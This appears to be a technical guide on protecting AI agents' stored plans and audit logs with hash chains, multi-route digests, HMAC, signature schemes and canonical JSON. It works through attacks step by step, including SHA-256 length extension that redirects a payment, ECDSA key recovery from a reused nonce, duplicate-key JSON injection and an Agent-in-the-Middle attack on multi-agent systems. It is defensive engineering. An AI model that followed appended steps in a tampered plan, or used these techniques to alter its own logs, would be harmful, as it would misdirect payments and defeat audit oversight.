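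Making a hash chain longer does little to stop an attacker from recomputing it. Dhekne measured SHA-256 checks at about 307 MiB per second on ordinary hardware. At that speed, recomputing a chain of a million 300-byte records would take about a second.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades records of agents' actions from level 0, with no protection, to level 3, with digital signatures. It places hash-chained records at level 2, above append-only records at level 1, because editing one entry invalidates the links after it. This helps against an attacker who can edit single entries but not the rest of the chain. An attacker who can rewrite the whole file can repair every link, so the ranking overestimates how well a chain protects against that attacker.

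The audit log in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* appears to give even less protection. The paper calls the log hash-chained but describes each line as carrying a hash of its own content. If so, an attacker who edits a line has to recompute only that line's hash, and can delete lines without affecting the check.

A chain becomes useful when the verifier gets its latest value from a safe place. Suppose the runtime copies hₙ every hour to a system that the log's administrators cannot change. Any edit to the first n records would then produce a different hₙ, so one protected digest covers all of them. Records added since the last copy remain exposed, and an attacker can also delete them from the end without breaking the chain. Signed logs protect the latest value with a key instead.

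### Moving the digest to another table

Some developers move the digest from the plan's row to a separate table, which helps only if different accounts can write to the two tables. In many systems the runtime writes both with the same password, so an intruder who steals it can change both. A separate file, storage folder or database gives no more protection if the same account can write there.

An attacker who can write only to the plan will still end up with a matching digest if a developer has set the database to recompute the digest whenever the plan changes. The same can happen if an overnight job recomputes digests that don't match their plans.

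To enforce the separation, the company can give the planning service an account that can add digests but not change existing ones, and give the verifier an account that can only read them. The runtime, which saves and moves plans, should have neither account. An administrator with full rights over both databases can still bypass these limits, so the company should repeat the earlier test with an administrator's account.

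### Putting a secret in front of the plan

Another common repair uses a secret key k. The runtime puts k in front of the plan m and stores the tag t = H(k ∥ m). With SHA-256, an attacker who doesn't know k can still compute the tag for any plan that consists of the original followed by some padding and extra text of their choice.

The weakness comes from how SHA-256 handles long messages. It first pads the end of the message with a byte of value 0x80, a run of zero bytes, and the message length in bits as an 8-byte number. It then divides the result into 64-byte blocks and mixes each block in turn into a 256-bit internal state, which starts at a fixed public value. The state after the last block is the digest.

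The tag is therefore the function's state after it has processed the secret. An attacker can load that state and continue hashing from there, which is called length extension.

Suppose the runtime stores the payment as this 48-byte line instead of as JSON, with a 32-byte key in front of it when it computes the tag:

```
invoice=4471&amount=1840.00&currency=EUR&to=3021
```

The attacker reads the line and its tag t from the plan store and takes these steps:

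1. Add the lengths of the key and the line: 32 + 48 = 80 bytes, or 640 bits.
2. Work out the padding that SHA-256 added. It takes 48 bytes to fill the second block: one byte of 0x80, 39 zero bytes, and the number 640 in the last 8 bytes.
3. Choose the text to add, here `&to=7788`.
4. Set SHA-256's internal state to t, as though it had just processed the first two blocks.
5. Process one more block containing `&to=7788` and the final padding for a message of 136 bytes. The result is the new tag t′.
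6. Save the original line, the 48 bytes of padding and `&to=7788` as the plan, with t′ as its tag.

The verifier puts the real key in front of this longer plan and hashes the result. The first two blocks are the same as before, so the state after them is t. The third block turns t into t′, so the tag matches. The plan contains two values for `to`, and many programs that read this format use the last one, so the executor pays account 7788.

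The attacker never learned the key and needed only its length. An attacker who doesn't know the length can prepare a version for every length from 1 to 64 bytes and see which one the verifier accepts. In 2009, Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo showed that the photo-sharing site Flickr had this weakness in how it authenticated requests from other programs.

The attacker can only append to a plan, so the damage depends on the plan's format. In the JSON version of the invoice plan, the padding and extra text would come after the closing bracket, and a strict parser would reject them. A format with one step per line is riskier if the executor skips lines it cannot read, because the attacker can add a new transfer on its own line. A plan in everyday language is also exposed, because a language model executing it may ignore the padding and follow the added step.

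Putting the secret at the end, as H(m ∥ k), stops length extension but makes the tag's security depend on the hash's collision resistance. An attacker who finds two suitable plans with the same digest can obtain a tag for one and use it on the other. SHA-3 resists length extension because its output doesn't reveal its full internal state. With SHA-256, the standard solution is HMAC, which uses the key in two nested hashes.

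### Sending the plan by several routes

A hash without a key can protect a plan in transit if the plan travels by several routes and the attacker controls fewer than half of them. Lun, Kolte and colleagues make the best case for this approach in *MIRROR* (2026). They designed it for agents that communicate through brokers or gateways that decrypt TLS traffic, where the operators do not want to manage signing keys.

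The sender uses an odd number of routes, k = 2t + 1. It sends the full message and its SHA-256 digest over t + 1 routes, and only the digest over the other t. The receiver waits for a limited time and counts the digests that arrive. If more than half of all k routes deliver the same digest, the receiver accepts a full message that matches that digest. Otherwise it rejects the message.

Three of the five routes carry the invoice plan and its digest, and the other two carry only the digest. An attacker who controls two routes can send the plan that pays 7788 with a correct digest for it, but the other three routes carry the digest of the original. An attacker who controls three routes has the majority, so the receiver accepts the forgery.

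Lun and colleagues prove the general rule by counting. If the attacker controls fewer than half of the k routes, the remaining routes form an honest majority that delivers H(m), so no other digest can reach a majority. The attacker could succeed only with a different message that has the digest H(m), which is again a second preimage. The receiver can also recover the original, because t + 1 routes carry the full message and the attacker controls at most t routes. The proof assumes that the sender and receiver are honest.

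This is another form of trusted reference digest. The attacker can write to some of the places that hold the digest, but not to enough of them to change the majority.

The researchers tested the method against their own version of the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, using a chain of three AutoGen agents working on programming problems, with five routes. The attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two routes and always succeeded when the attacker controlled three or more. The researchers acknowledge that the proof already implies this result, so the test mainly shows that their software follows the rule.

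They also compared the method with using a language model to judge whether messages look suspicious. On MetaGPT with no defence, the attack succeeded on 90 percent of one set of programming problems and 100 percent of another. Multiple routes reduced both figures to zero without using extra language-model tokens. The judge stopped only some of the attacks and used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended system. On the other frameworks, the judge stopped nearly all the attacks, but in one setting it also blocked 44.2 percent of harmless outputs.

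The harder requirement is that the routes must fail independently. If one provider runs all five, an intruder at that provider controls all five. Lun and colleagues therefore group routes that share a provider, region or administrator, and require the compromised groups to contain fewer than half the routes in total. For five routes, this gives:

| Routes per provider | Safe if any one provider is compromised? | Safe if any two are compromised? |
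|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | Not applicable |
| 3, 1, 1 | No | No |
| 2, 2, 1 | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes |

A company may not know which routes belong together. For example, two providers might rent the same servers from a third. The experiments do not show how often this happens, because all the test routes shared one backend and the researchers simulated control of individual routes. By the researchers' own rule, the test system would have had no protection against someone who broke into that backend.

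Ordinary failures reduce the margin too. If one of five routes is compromised and two others are down, only two correct digests arrive, so the receiver rejects the genuine plan. The software also replaces routes that disagree with the majority or respond too late. Lun and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by slowing uncompromised routes until the software replaces them.

The company could apply the same idea to a plan that waits overnight by keeping copies in five databases and accepting the majority version. But if the runtime has the passwords to all five, an attacker who takes over the runtime can change every copy. The company would therefore need five separately controlled databases to protect one short plan. With a signature, it can detect a change using only one copy and one route. Lun and colleagues themselves recommend signatures wherever a system for managing keys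 already exists.

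## Choosing a message authentication code or a signature scheme

A company can protect its plans with a key by using HMAC, which is a MAC, or one of the signature schemes Ed25519, ECDSA, RSA-PSS and ML-DSA. Any of them can reveal that 3021 was changed to 7788 in a plan. They differ mainly in who can forge a plan after a break-in and in how long a signature can be trusted.

### The forgery game

All these schemes must be secure in the forgery game described earlier, in which the attacker collects valid tags on plans of their choice and wins by producing a valid tag for a new plan. Cryptographers call this security property existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack.

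"Existential" means that a forged signature on any new plan counts, even a meaningless one. In the simplest form of RSA, the signature on a number m is m^d mod N, where d is the private exponent, so multiplying the signatures on m₁ and m₂ gives a valid signature on m₁ · m₂. That product would almost certainly be gibberish that no executor could run, but it still counts as a forgery. A scheme that prevents even these forgeries is safe with any plan format, so the company does not have to work out which forgeries its executor would reject.

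Resubmitting an old plan with its tag doesn't count as a win, and neither does persuading the signer to tag a harmful plan.

In the stricter game for strong unforgeability, the attacker also wins by finding a new tag for an old plan. This matters if software uses tags to identify plans. Suppose the executor records the signature on each plan it has paid and rejects repeats. With ECDSA, anyone can turn a valid signature (r, s) into a second valid one, (r, n − s), where n is a public constant. The attacker could then resubmit the paid plan with the new signature, and the executor would send another 1,840 euros. The executor should instead record a plan number that the signature covers.

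### HMAC for a single trusted runtime

HMAC hashes the plan together with the key, then hashes the result together with the key again:

HMAC(k, p) = H((k₀ ⊕ opad) ∥ H((k₀ ⊕ ipad) ∥ p))

With SHA-256, k₀ is the key padded with zero bytes to 64 bytes. The constant ipad is the byte 0x36 repeated 64 times, opad is the byte 0x5c repeated 64 times, and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive or. The outer hash hides the inner hash's final internal state, which prevents length extension.

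Python's standard library includes everything the runtime needs:

```
import hashlib, hmac, secrets

key = secrets.token_bytes(32)

def tag(plan):
    return hmac.new(key, plan, hashlib.sha256).digest()

def accepts(plan, stored_tag):
    return hmac.compare_digest(tag(plan), stored_tag)
```

The last line uses `compare_digest` because an ordinary comparison may stop at the first byte that differs. An attacker who can submit many guesses and time the answers precisely could then find the right tag one byte at a time. That would take at most 256 × 32 = 8,192 different guesses, though each might need many repetitions to get a clear timing.

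HMAC is the right choice when one trusted runtime both tags and checks the plan. In the invoice example, the runtime saves the plan in the evening and loads it in the morning, so no other program needs the key. A signature would add little here, because an intruder who took over the runtime could use its private key too.

HMAC works less well if the company runs five executors on separate machines with the same key, because an intruder who breaks into one can forge plans for the other four.

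The planning service could share a different key with each executor. An intruder who took over one executor could then forge plans only for that executor. But a plan that any of the five executors might pick up would need five tags, and if all six components could send plans to one another, they would need 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 keys. Alternatively, some key management services can let an account check MACs without letting it create them, but each check then requires a call to the service.

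No arrangement of HMAC keys works well for an outside auditor. The auditor would need the key to check a tag, and could then use it to forge plans. Even a trusted auditor couldn't rely on a valid tag, because the company also has the key and could have tagged a made-up plan the day before the audit.

### Ed25519 step by step

If verifiers should be able to check plans but not sign them, Ed25519 is usually the best default. *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) specifies it on an elliptic curve, a set of points that anyone can add together with a fixed formula. Adding n copies of a public starting point B gives the point [n]B. A computer can do this quickly even if n has 76 digits, but nobody knows a practical way to recover n from [n]B on an ordinary computer. Adding L copies of B, where L is a prime slightly larger than 2^252, gives the curve's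 equivalent of zero, so calculations with n only need its remainder after division by L.

The signer creates its keys once:

1. Generate 32 random bytes. This is the private key.
2. Hash it with SHA-512, which gives 64 bytes.
3. Set a few bits of the first half to fixed values and read that half as a secret number s. Keep the second half as a secret prefix.
4. Compute A = [s]B. Its 32-byte encoding is the public key.

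To sign a plan p, the signer computes:

1. r = SHA-512(prefix ∥ p) mod L
2. R = [r]B
3. h = SHA-512(R ∥ A ∥ p) mod L
4. S = (r + h · s) mod L

The signature consists of R and S, which take up 32 bytes each. The verifier then does the following:

1. Reject the signature unless it is 64 bytes long, R and A are valid points, and S is smaller than L.
2. Compute h from R, A and the plan it received.
3. Accept if [S]B = R + [h]A.

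A genuine signature passes because

[S]B = [r + h · s]B = [r]B + [h]([s]B) = R + [h]A.

If an attacker changes the account number, h changes, and computing an S that fits the new h requires the secret s. It is also hard to pick S first and solve R = [S]B − [h]A for R, because h is a hash of data that includes R, so every new R changes h.

An Ed25519 signer derives r from the plan and a secret, so it needs no random number for each signature. Ed25519 also stays secure if someone finds collisions in SHA-512, unlike schemes that sign a plain hash of the plan. The signer has to process the plan twice, but this is trivial for a few hundred bytes. A variant called Ed25519ph hashes the plan first and loses the protection against collisions.

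Implementation mistakes can still weaken the scheme. If a verifier doesn't check that S is smaller than L, an attacker can replace S with S + L to get a second valid signature, since [L]B is zero. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* lists a related bug in the sample verifier that Josefsson and Liusvaara published. The code should reject signatures of the wrong length, but it lacks the Python keyword `raise`, so it creates the error and continues. Because it reads S with the least significant byte first, it would still accept a valid signature with a zero byte added to the end. Josefsson and Liusvaara offer the code only as an illustration and warn against using it in production.

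A more serious mistake is to use a signing function that takes the public key as a separate input. An attacker who can get it to sign the same plan twice, once with a wrong public key, receives two signatures with the same r but different values of h. Subtracting their S values gives S − S′ = (h − h′) · s mod L, which reveals the private scalar s. The company should use a maintained library whose signing function accepts only the private key and the message.

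### ECDSA and the repeated number

Many security chips, smart cards and older hardware modules support ECDSA on the P-256 curve but not Ed25519. A company that wants to keep its private key in such a device may have to use ECDSA.

Let G be the starting point of P-256 and n the prime number of steps after which it returns to zero. The private key is a number d, the public key is Q = [d]G, and z is the plan's SHA-256 digest read as a number. To sign, the signer does the following:

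1. Choose a secret random number k between 1 and n − 1.
2. Compute [k]G and let r be its x-coordinate mod n.
3. Compute s = k⁻¹(z + r · d) mod n.

The signature is (r, s). The signer starts again if either number is zero, which is very unlikely. The verifier computes the point [z · s⁻¹]G + [r · s⁻¹]Q and accepts if its x-coordinate mod n equals r. For a genuine signature this point is [k]G, because s⁻¹(z + r · d) = k.

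Cryptographers often call k a nonce, a number for use only once. If the signer uses the same k for two different plans, anyone who sees both signatures can compute the private key. Both signatures contain the same r, so the repetition is easy to spot in a plan store. The attacker has two equations:

s₁ = k⁻¹(z₁ + r · d) mod n

s₂ = k⁻¹(z₂ + r · d) mod n

Subtracting them removes d, which leaves s₁ − s₂ = k⁻¹(z₁ − z₂). The attacker knows everything in this equation except k and can therefore solve for it:

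k = (z₁ − z₂) · (s₁ − s₂)⁻¹ mod n

Putting k back into the first equation gives the private key:

d = (s₁ · k − z₁) · r⁻¹ mod n

The calculation is just as easy with 256-bit numbers as with the small ones in this example, where n = 101, r = 20, z₁ = 50 and z₂ = 8, and the signatures have s₁ = 19 and s₂ = 97. Then z₁ − z₂ = 42 and s₁ − s₂ = −78, which is 23 mod 101. The inverse of 23 is 22, so k = 42 × 22 mod 101 = 15. The attacker then computes s₁ · k − z₁ = 235, which is 33 mod 101, and multiplies it by 96, the inverse of 20, to get d = 37.

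In 2010, the group fail0verflow showed that Sony had used the same k for every signature on PlayStation 3 software, which exposed the private key. If a company starts two copies of an agent system's signer from one saved virtual machine, both may have the same random number generator state and so choose the same k for different plans. Even slightly predictable values of k can reveal the key after enough signatures.

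NIST's 2023 signature standard allows a deterministic form of ECDSA, which derives k from the private key and the plan's digest. A company that signs in software should use this form. If a device chooses k internally, the company depends on the quality of the device's random number generator.

### Reasons to choose RSA-PSS

RSA-PSS is safer than the simple form of RSA in the forgery game. The signer combines the plan's hash with a random value and fixed padding, then raises the result to the private exponent. The padding prevents the multiplication trick because the product of two padded values almost never has the right structure. Repeating the random value doesn't reveal the private key, unlike repeating k in ECDSA.

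The usual reason to choose RSA over a better scheme is compatibility. For example, a bank's gateway or an old hardware module may accept only RSA.

Verification speed can be another reason to choose RSA over Ed25519. Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* compares CPU times collected in June 2026, in which RSA with a 2,048-bit key takes about a third as long as Ed25519 to verify a signature but more than 500 times as long to create one. RSA therefore suits a signature that the company creates once and thousands of machines verify. An invoice plan is usually signed once and checked once or twice, so it gains nothing from faster verification. RSA also needs a longer key to match Ed25519's strength. In slides on the move to new algorithms, NIST's Andy Regenscheid (2026) rates RSA with a 3,072-bit key at 128 bits of security. Signatures made with that key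 are 384 bytes long, six times the size of Ed25519's.

### ML-DSA and SLH-DSA

A powerful enough quantum computer could compute the private key from the public key in RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519. Nobody has built one, but governments have set dates for replacing these schemes. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST finalised its plan on 27 October 2026. NIST will deprecate the vulnerable schemes after 2030, which means people may still use them at their own risk. It will disallow them for new protection after 2035. The most sensitive US federal systems must switch to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031.

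These rules do not bind every private business, as Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) points out, though they affect companies that supply the government. They also do not affect HMAC-SHA-256. NIST believes that approved shared-key methods with at least 128 bits of conventional security will remain strong enough.

NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) defines ML-DSA, the main replacement for Ed25519. ML-DSA has a similar structure to Ed25519 but uses matrices and vectors instead of curve points. The public key contains a matrix **A** and a vector **t** = **A** · **s₁** + **s₂**, where **s₁** and **s₂** are secret vectors with small entries. Recovering the secrets from **A** and **t** appears to be infeasible even for a quantum computer.

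Without the steps that compress the data, signing works like this:

1. Choose a fresh secret vector **y** with fairly small entries, compute **w** = **A** · **y**, and round it.
2. Hash the plan with the rounded **w** to get a value c.
3. Compute **z** = **y** + c · **s₁**. If **z** has entries that are too large, or a check on the rounding fails, start again with a new **y**.

The verifier computes **A** · **z** − c · **t**, which equals **w** − c · **s₂**. Because c · **s₂** is small, rounding this gives the same result as rounding **w**. The verifier then hashes the rounded value with the plan and checks that the hash equals c.

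The restarts in step 3 keep the signatures from gradually revealing **s₁**. The standard's medium version, ML-DSA-65, takes 5.1 attempts on average. Using the same **y** for two plans would reveal **s₁**, because **z** − **z′** = (c − c′) · **s₁**. Repeating k in ECDSA exposes the secret key in much the same way. By default, the signer derives **y** from a stored secret, the plan and fresh random data, so a faulty random number generator alone does not cause a repetition. NIST also permits signing without fresh random data, but advises against it where an attacker might measure or disturb the hardware and the company has no other protection.

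An ML-DSA-65 signature is 3,309 bytes, around ten times the size of the invoice plan. Some governments require the largest version, ML-DSA-87, which has 4,627-byte signatures, but most companies have no such rule to follow. Live Trading News' *KXCO Now Verifies ML-DSA-87 in Consensus* (2026), a promotional article for a blockchain company, quotes an Australian government manual that will stop approving ML-DSA-65 after 2030.

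SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised on the same day, relies only on the security of hash functions, so it could still be used if mathematicians found a weakness in the lattice problems behind ML-DSA. Its public key is 32 bytes, but its signatures are large and signing is slow. Cloudflare's comparison includes two versions with 128-bit security. The more compact one has 7,856-byte signatures and takes 14,000 times as long to sign as ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA. If ML-DSA-44 takes a tenth of a millisecond to sign, this version of SLH-DSA takes 1.4 seconds.

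NIST is also working on versions for signers that make few signatures. One in Cloudflare's table has 3,856-byte signatures and allows about 16.8 million of them per key, enough for 1,000 plans a day for 45 years. But signing takes seven million times as long as with ML-DSA-44, or nearly 12 minutes under the same assumption. That delay might be acceptable for a yearly software release, but not for a queue of payments.

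### Waiting for FN-DSA

FN-DSA, which is based on Falcon, would have much shorter signatures than ML-DSA. FN-DSA-512 uses an 897-byte public key and a 666-byte signature. NIST selected the scheme for standardisation, but the standard, FIPS 206, is late.

DigiCert (2025) reported that NIST had submitted a draft of FIPS 206 for approval on 28 August 2025. Perlner, in *FIPS 206 Status Update*, told a conference that the draft was essentially complete. But NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* publication list still didn't include it in August 2026. The final version of FIPS 206 is expected in late 2026 or early 2027, according to a draft on message formats from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards.

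Falcon is also difficult to program safely. Signing uses floating-point arithmetic, which can round differently on different machines, and a small error in the distribution of the signatures can leak the private key. Perlner said NIST planned to forbid deterministic signing because such errors could produce two different signatures for the same hash. Some libraries already include Falcon, but the company should not sign its plans with it until the standard is final and tested products exist. Cloudflare likewise advises using ML-DSA for the first migration from older schemes instead of waiting for better ones.

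### Plans that expire and records that last

The quantum threat matters less for a short-lived plan. If the invoice plan expires after 15 minutes, an attacker who computes the Ed25519 private key in 2036 can't use it to redirect a payment made in 2026. Encrypted data is more exposed, because attackers can store it now and decrypt it later. For signing plans, the company only has to replace its Ed25519 keys before quantum computers become a realistic danger. Past changes of this kind have taken 10 to 20 years, so the company should at least make sure now that its software can switch schemes.

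A signature used as evidence has to stay secure for longer. Suppose the supplier and the company argue in 2038 about who approved a payment in 2026. If a quantum computer can recover the old private key by then, a valid Ed25519 signature no longer shows who signed the plan. The company could deny an approval it gave, and an outsider could forge one.

The company can sign such records with ML-DSA from the start. Help Net Security's *Asqav* describes an open-source Python library that signs each action an AI agent takes with ML-DSA-65 and attaches a timestamp using a standard protocol. An independent timestamp helps show that a signature existed before the old schemes became unsafe. But a timestamp usually depends on a signature too, and if that signature uses RSA, it will need replacing by the same date.

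The company can protect all its archived Ed25519 signatures with one ML-DSA signature. It computes a digest of the whole archive, signs the digest with ML-DSA and has an outside service timestamp the result. It has to do this while Ed25519 is still secure.

### Signing with two schemes at once

Hybrid signing puts two signatures on the same plan, for example one from Ed25519 and one from ML-DSA-65, and the verifier accepts the plan only if both are valid. An attacker has to break both schemes to forge a plan. This protects against a future quantum computer and against an undiscovered flaw in ML-DSA or the newer software that implements it.

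Such flaws are possible. Cloudflare recalls that researchers broke SIKE, a key-exchange candidate, late in the competition that produced ML-DSA. But NIST had already held SIKE back because of doubts about it, and SIKE's mathematics is unrelated to ML-DSA's.

The verifier of a hybrid must reject a plan if either signature is missing or invalid. If it accepts either signature alone, an attacker needs to break only the weaker scheme. A company that introduces ML-DSA gradually gets no protection from the new signature at any verifier that treats it as optional, even if the company made it optional only to keep older executors working.

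The two signatures together take 3,373 bytes, only 64 more than ML-DSA-65 alone. The bigger drawbacks are a second key to protect and more code that can go wrong. For these reasons, NIST regards hybrids as a temporary measure, according to MeriTalk.

### The schemes compared

The sizes below come from the standards and NIST's figures, except those for SLH-DSA and FN-DSA, which come from Cloudflare. The speeds given as numbers are also Cloudflare's and show CPU time relative to ML-DSA-44, so lower numbers are faster. Hardware support varies by product, so the company should check the exact model and firmware.

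| Scheme | Key needed to check | Tag or signature | Time to sign / verify | Hardware support | Main implementation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA-256 | 32 bytes, secret | 32 bytes | Far below any signature scheme | Very wide | Too many holders of the key |
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 0.15 / 1.3 | Common in newer devices | Missing checks, or a signing function that accepts any public key |
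| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Similar to Ed25519 | Very wide | Repeated or predictable k |
| RSA-PSS, 3,072 bits | 384 bytes | 384 bytes | 80 / 0.4 with 2,048 bits, slower with 3,072 | Very wide, including old devices | Wrong padding settings |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 1 / 1 | New and still limited | Leaks through timing, power use or induced faults |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | Slower than ML-DSA-44 | New and still limited | As for ML-DSA-44 |
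| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 14,000 / 40 | Rare | Faults during signing |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 bytes | 666 bytes | 3 / 0.7 | Wait for the standard | Floating-point errors that leak the key |

Software support for ML-DSA is ahead of official validation. CIQ (2026), a Linux vendor, reported that two widely used cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL 3.5 and NSS, included ML-DSA, but it expected its own version of NSS to complete the US government's validation of cryptographic modules only in 2027. A company whose customers require validated modules may therefore have to wait to use it.

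For most agent systems, the size of the signatures is a manageable cost. With 1,000 plans a day and one signature on each, the company would store this much:

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-65 |
|---|---|---|
| One signature | 64 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| One day | 64,000 bytes | 3,309,000 bytes |
| One year | 23.4 MB | 1.21 GB |
| Ten years | 234 MB | 12.1 GB |

ML-DSA-65 needs about 52 times as much space, but ten years of its signatures would still fit on a cheap memory stick. The size matters more if the company signs every tool call separately, or if a queue or message header has a strict size limit. In base64, each ML-DSA-65 signature is 4,412 characters long.

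### Matching the scheme to the attacker

The company can now take the attackers from its inventory and choose a scheme for each:

- If the attacker can write to the plan store but can't reach the one trusted runtime that tags and checks plans, use HMAC-SHA-256 with a random 32-byte key.
- If the attacker might take over an executor, or someone outside the company has to check plans, use Ed25519. Choose ECDSA P-256 if the hardware doesn't support Ed25519, and RSA-PSS if a partner accepts nothing else.
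- If the attacker might have a quantum computer while the signature still matters, use ML-DSA-65, with Ed25519 beside it if the company wants protection against a flaw in the newer scheme.
- If a signature has to last for decades, nobody will be able to replace it, and the company makes few of them, consider SLH-DSA.

One plan may need two schemes. Suppose a plan goes to five executors, and an auditor may ask about it ten years later. The planning service can sign the plan with Ed25519 for the queue and separately sign the archived copy with ML-DSA-65. The executors then handle only 64-byte signatures, and the auditor has a signature that should still count as evidence after Ed25519 signatures no longer do.

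## Deciding exactly what to sign

A signature covers bytes, but the executor acts on the plan that a program parses from them. If that plan can differ from what was signed, an attacker may change what the executor does without invalidating the signature. An attacker can also reuse a genuine signature when the signed bytes leave out important facts, such as who asked for the payment or when the plan expires. The company therefore has to decide which bytes represent a plan and which facts they must contain.

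### One plan, several byte sequences

These two lines contain the same shortened payment step:

```
{"amount":"1840.00","to":"3021"}
{"to": "3021", "amount": "1840.00"}
```

The order of names in a JSON object and the spaces between items have no meaning, so a program reads the same amount and account from both lines. But the first line is 32 bytes long and the second is 35, so a signature on one is invalid for the other.

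This often happens without an attacker. The documentation of *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a library for a protocol between agents, says that the usual JSON libraries in Rust and Python order the same data differently. PostgreSQL's `jsonb` column type discards spaces and may reorder keys. If the runtime saves the signed plan in such a column, the signature check fails the next morning and the supplier does not get paid.

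Signing whatever the database returns would be an unsafe repair, because it would also give a valid signature to any edit an attacker had made overnight.

### One byte sequence, two plans

A more dangerous problem arises when two programs read different plans from the same bytes:

```
{"amount":"1840.00","to":"7788","to":"3021"}
```

Python and JavaScript keep the last value of a repeated name, so they read 3021. Some other parsers return the first, 7788. If the verifier and the executor use different parsers, the verifier can approve one account while the executor pays the other.

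CouchDB, a database, had this flaw until 2017. Its JavaScript code checked the last `roles` entry in a new user record, while its Erlang code granted permissions from the first. An ordinary user could submit a record with two `roles` entries and become an administrator.

A dishonest supplier might get a repeated name into the plan before anyone signs it. Suppose the runtime builds the JSON by pasting the invoice's reference between two quotation marks. The supplier prints this reference on the invoice:

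```
A17","to":"7788
```

The pasted text closes the reference early and adds a second `to`. A check before signing that reads the first value finds 3021 and approves the plan, and an executor that reads the last value pays 7788. The runtime should build JSON with a library that escapes quotation marks, and every program that reads a plan should reject repeated names. Python's standard parser needs a few extra lines for this:

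```
import json

def no_repeats(pairs):
    if len({name for name, _ in pairs}) != len(pairs):
        raise ValueError("repeated name")
    return dict(pairs)

plan = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=no_repeats)
```

Large numbers cause the same kind of disagreement. Python reads the account number 9007199254740993 exactly, but JavaScript stores it as a floating-point number and gets 9007199254740992. Account numbers and amounts should therefore be strings, as they are in the invoice plan.

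### Canonical JSON

One remedy is to convert every plan to a canonical form, a single agreed byte sequence, before signing and again before checking. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define the most widely used canonical form for JSON:

- Remove all spaces and line breaks between items.
- Sort the names in every object, including nested ones, but leave the order of lists alone.
- Write strings and numbers as JavaScript does, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5.
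- Encode the result in UTF-8.

The payment step of the invoice plan then always becomes:

```
{"args":{"amount":"1840.00","currency":"EUR","to_account_ending":"3021"},"step":3,"tool":"transfer"}
```

Because lists keep their order, the signature also covers the order of the steps. The plan remains ordinary JSON, so an administrator can read it in the database and a program can reformat it without invalidating the signature.

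The signer and verifier must follow the rules exactly. Python's option for sorting names isn't enough, because Python writes 1840.0 where the canonical form has 1840. The rules also leave Unicode text unchanged, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as "e" plus an accent give different bytes even though they look identical.

Canonical JSON also has a weakness, because the verifier checks the signature against the parsed plan, not the stored text. An attacker without the key can replace the signed plan with the version above that names both 7788 and 3021. A verifier that keeps the last value and doesn't check for repeated names will produce the original canonical form and find the signature valid. If the executor then reads the stored text with a parser that keeps the first value, it pays 7788. Rundgren and colleagues forbid repeated names and require the application to check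 for them before it checks the signature. The verifier should also pass its parsed plan to the executor, so that the executor doesn't parse the text again.

Two plans can mean the same thing to a business and still have different canonical forms. For example, the strings "1840.00" and "1840.0" name the same amount but have different canonical forms. The same is true of a plan that omits a default value and one that states it. *JCS Canonicalisation Discipline for Agentic-Payment Receipts*, an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, adds rules that programs apply before canonicalising. Each receipt also includes the version of the rules used, so that someone can still check the receipt years later.

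### Signing the exact bytes with their type

The other remedy is to stop treating the plan as JSON until the signature check is over. The signer produces the plan's bytes once, signs them, and sends the same bytes along with the signature. The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), which many software publishers use, works this way. According to Sigstore's *package dsse*, part of a project for signing software, the signer signs this sequence:

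"DSSEv1" ∥ space ∥ LEN(type) ∥ space ∥ type ∥ space ∥ LEN(payload) ∥ space ∥ payload

The payload is the plan, the type is a short text that states what kind of document it is, and LEN gives a length in bytes as a decimal number. For the 32-byte payment step, the signer would sign these 79 bytes:

```
DSSEv1 33 application/vnd.example.plan+json 32 {"amount":"1840.00","to":"3021"}
```

The type prevents an attacker from passing off one kind of document as another. Suppose the planning service uses the same key to sign final plans and drafts that a manager will review. Without the type, an attacker could put a signed draft on the queue as a final plan. The lengths fix where the type ends and the payload begins. If the signer joined the two without their lengths, the type `plan` with a payload starting with `2` would give the same bytes as the type `plan2` with the rest of that payload.

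JFrog's *Evidence Envelope*, the documentation of a company that sells software tools, shows how the pieces fit together:

```
{
  "payload": "<the plan in base64>",
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.example.plan+json",
  "signatures": [
    {"keyid": "planner-2026", "sig": "<signature in base64>"}
  ]
}
```

The envelope is JSON, and a database may reorder its fields. This is harmless because the payload is a single string, which reformatting doesn't change. The list of signatures can also hold a manager's approval or an ML-DSA signature alongside an Ed25519 one.

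To check an envelope, the verifier should:

1. Decode the payload from base64.
2. Rebuild the signed sequence from the type and the payload, and check the signature with a public key it already trusts. The `keyid` is only a hint about which key to try.
3. Reject any type other than the one it expects.
4. Parse the decoded bytes, reject repeated names, and pass the result to the executor.

An attacker without the key cannot insert a second account number, because any change to the payload invalidates the signature. However, the plan stored in the database must be decoded before anyone can read it. Developers often store a readable copy next to the envelope, which is safe only if the executor never uses that copy.

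Neither remedy helps if a language model rewords the plan before passing it on. *Signed but Not Safe* describes this brittleness as a drawback of signing, because a harmless relay that re-encodes a signed list causes a rejection, whereas an unsigned list would have silently lost a requirement.

### JWS and COSE

JSON Web Signature (JWS) also protects exact bytes. The signer encodes a header and the payload in base64url, joins them with a full stop, and signs the result. JWS is a sensible choice when a bank or other partner already uses it, and almost every programming language has a library for it.

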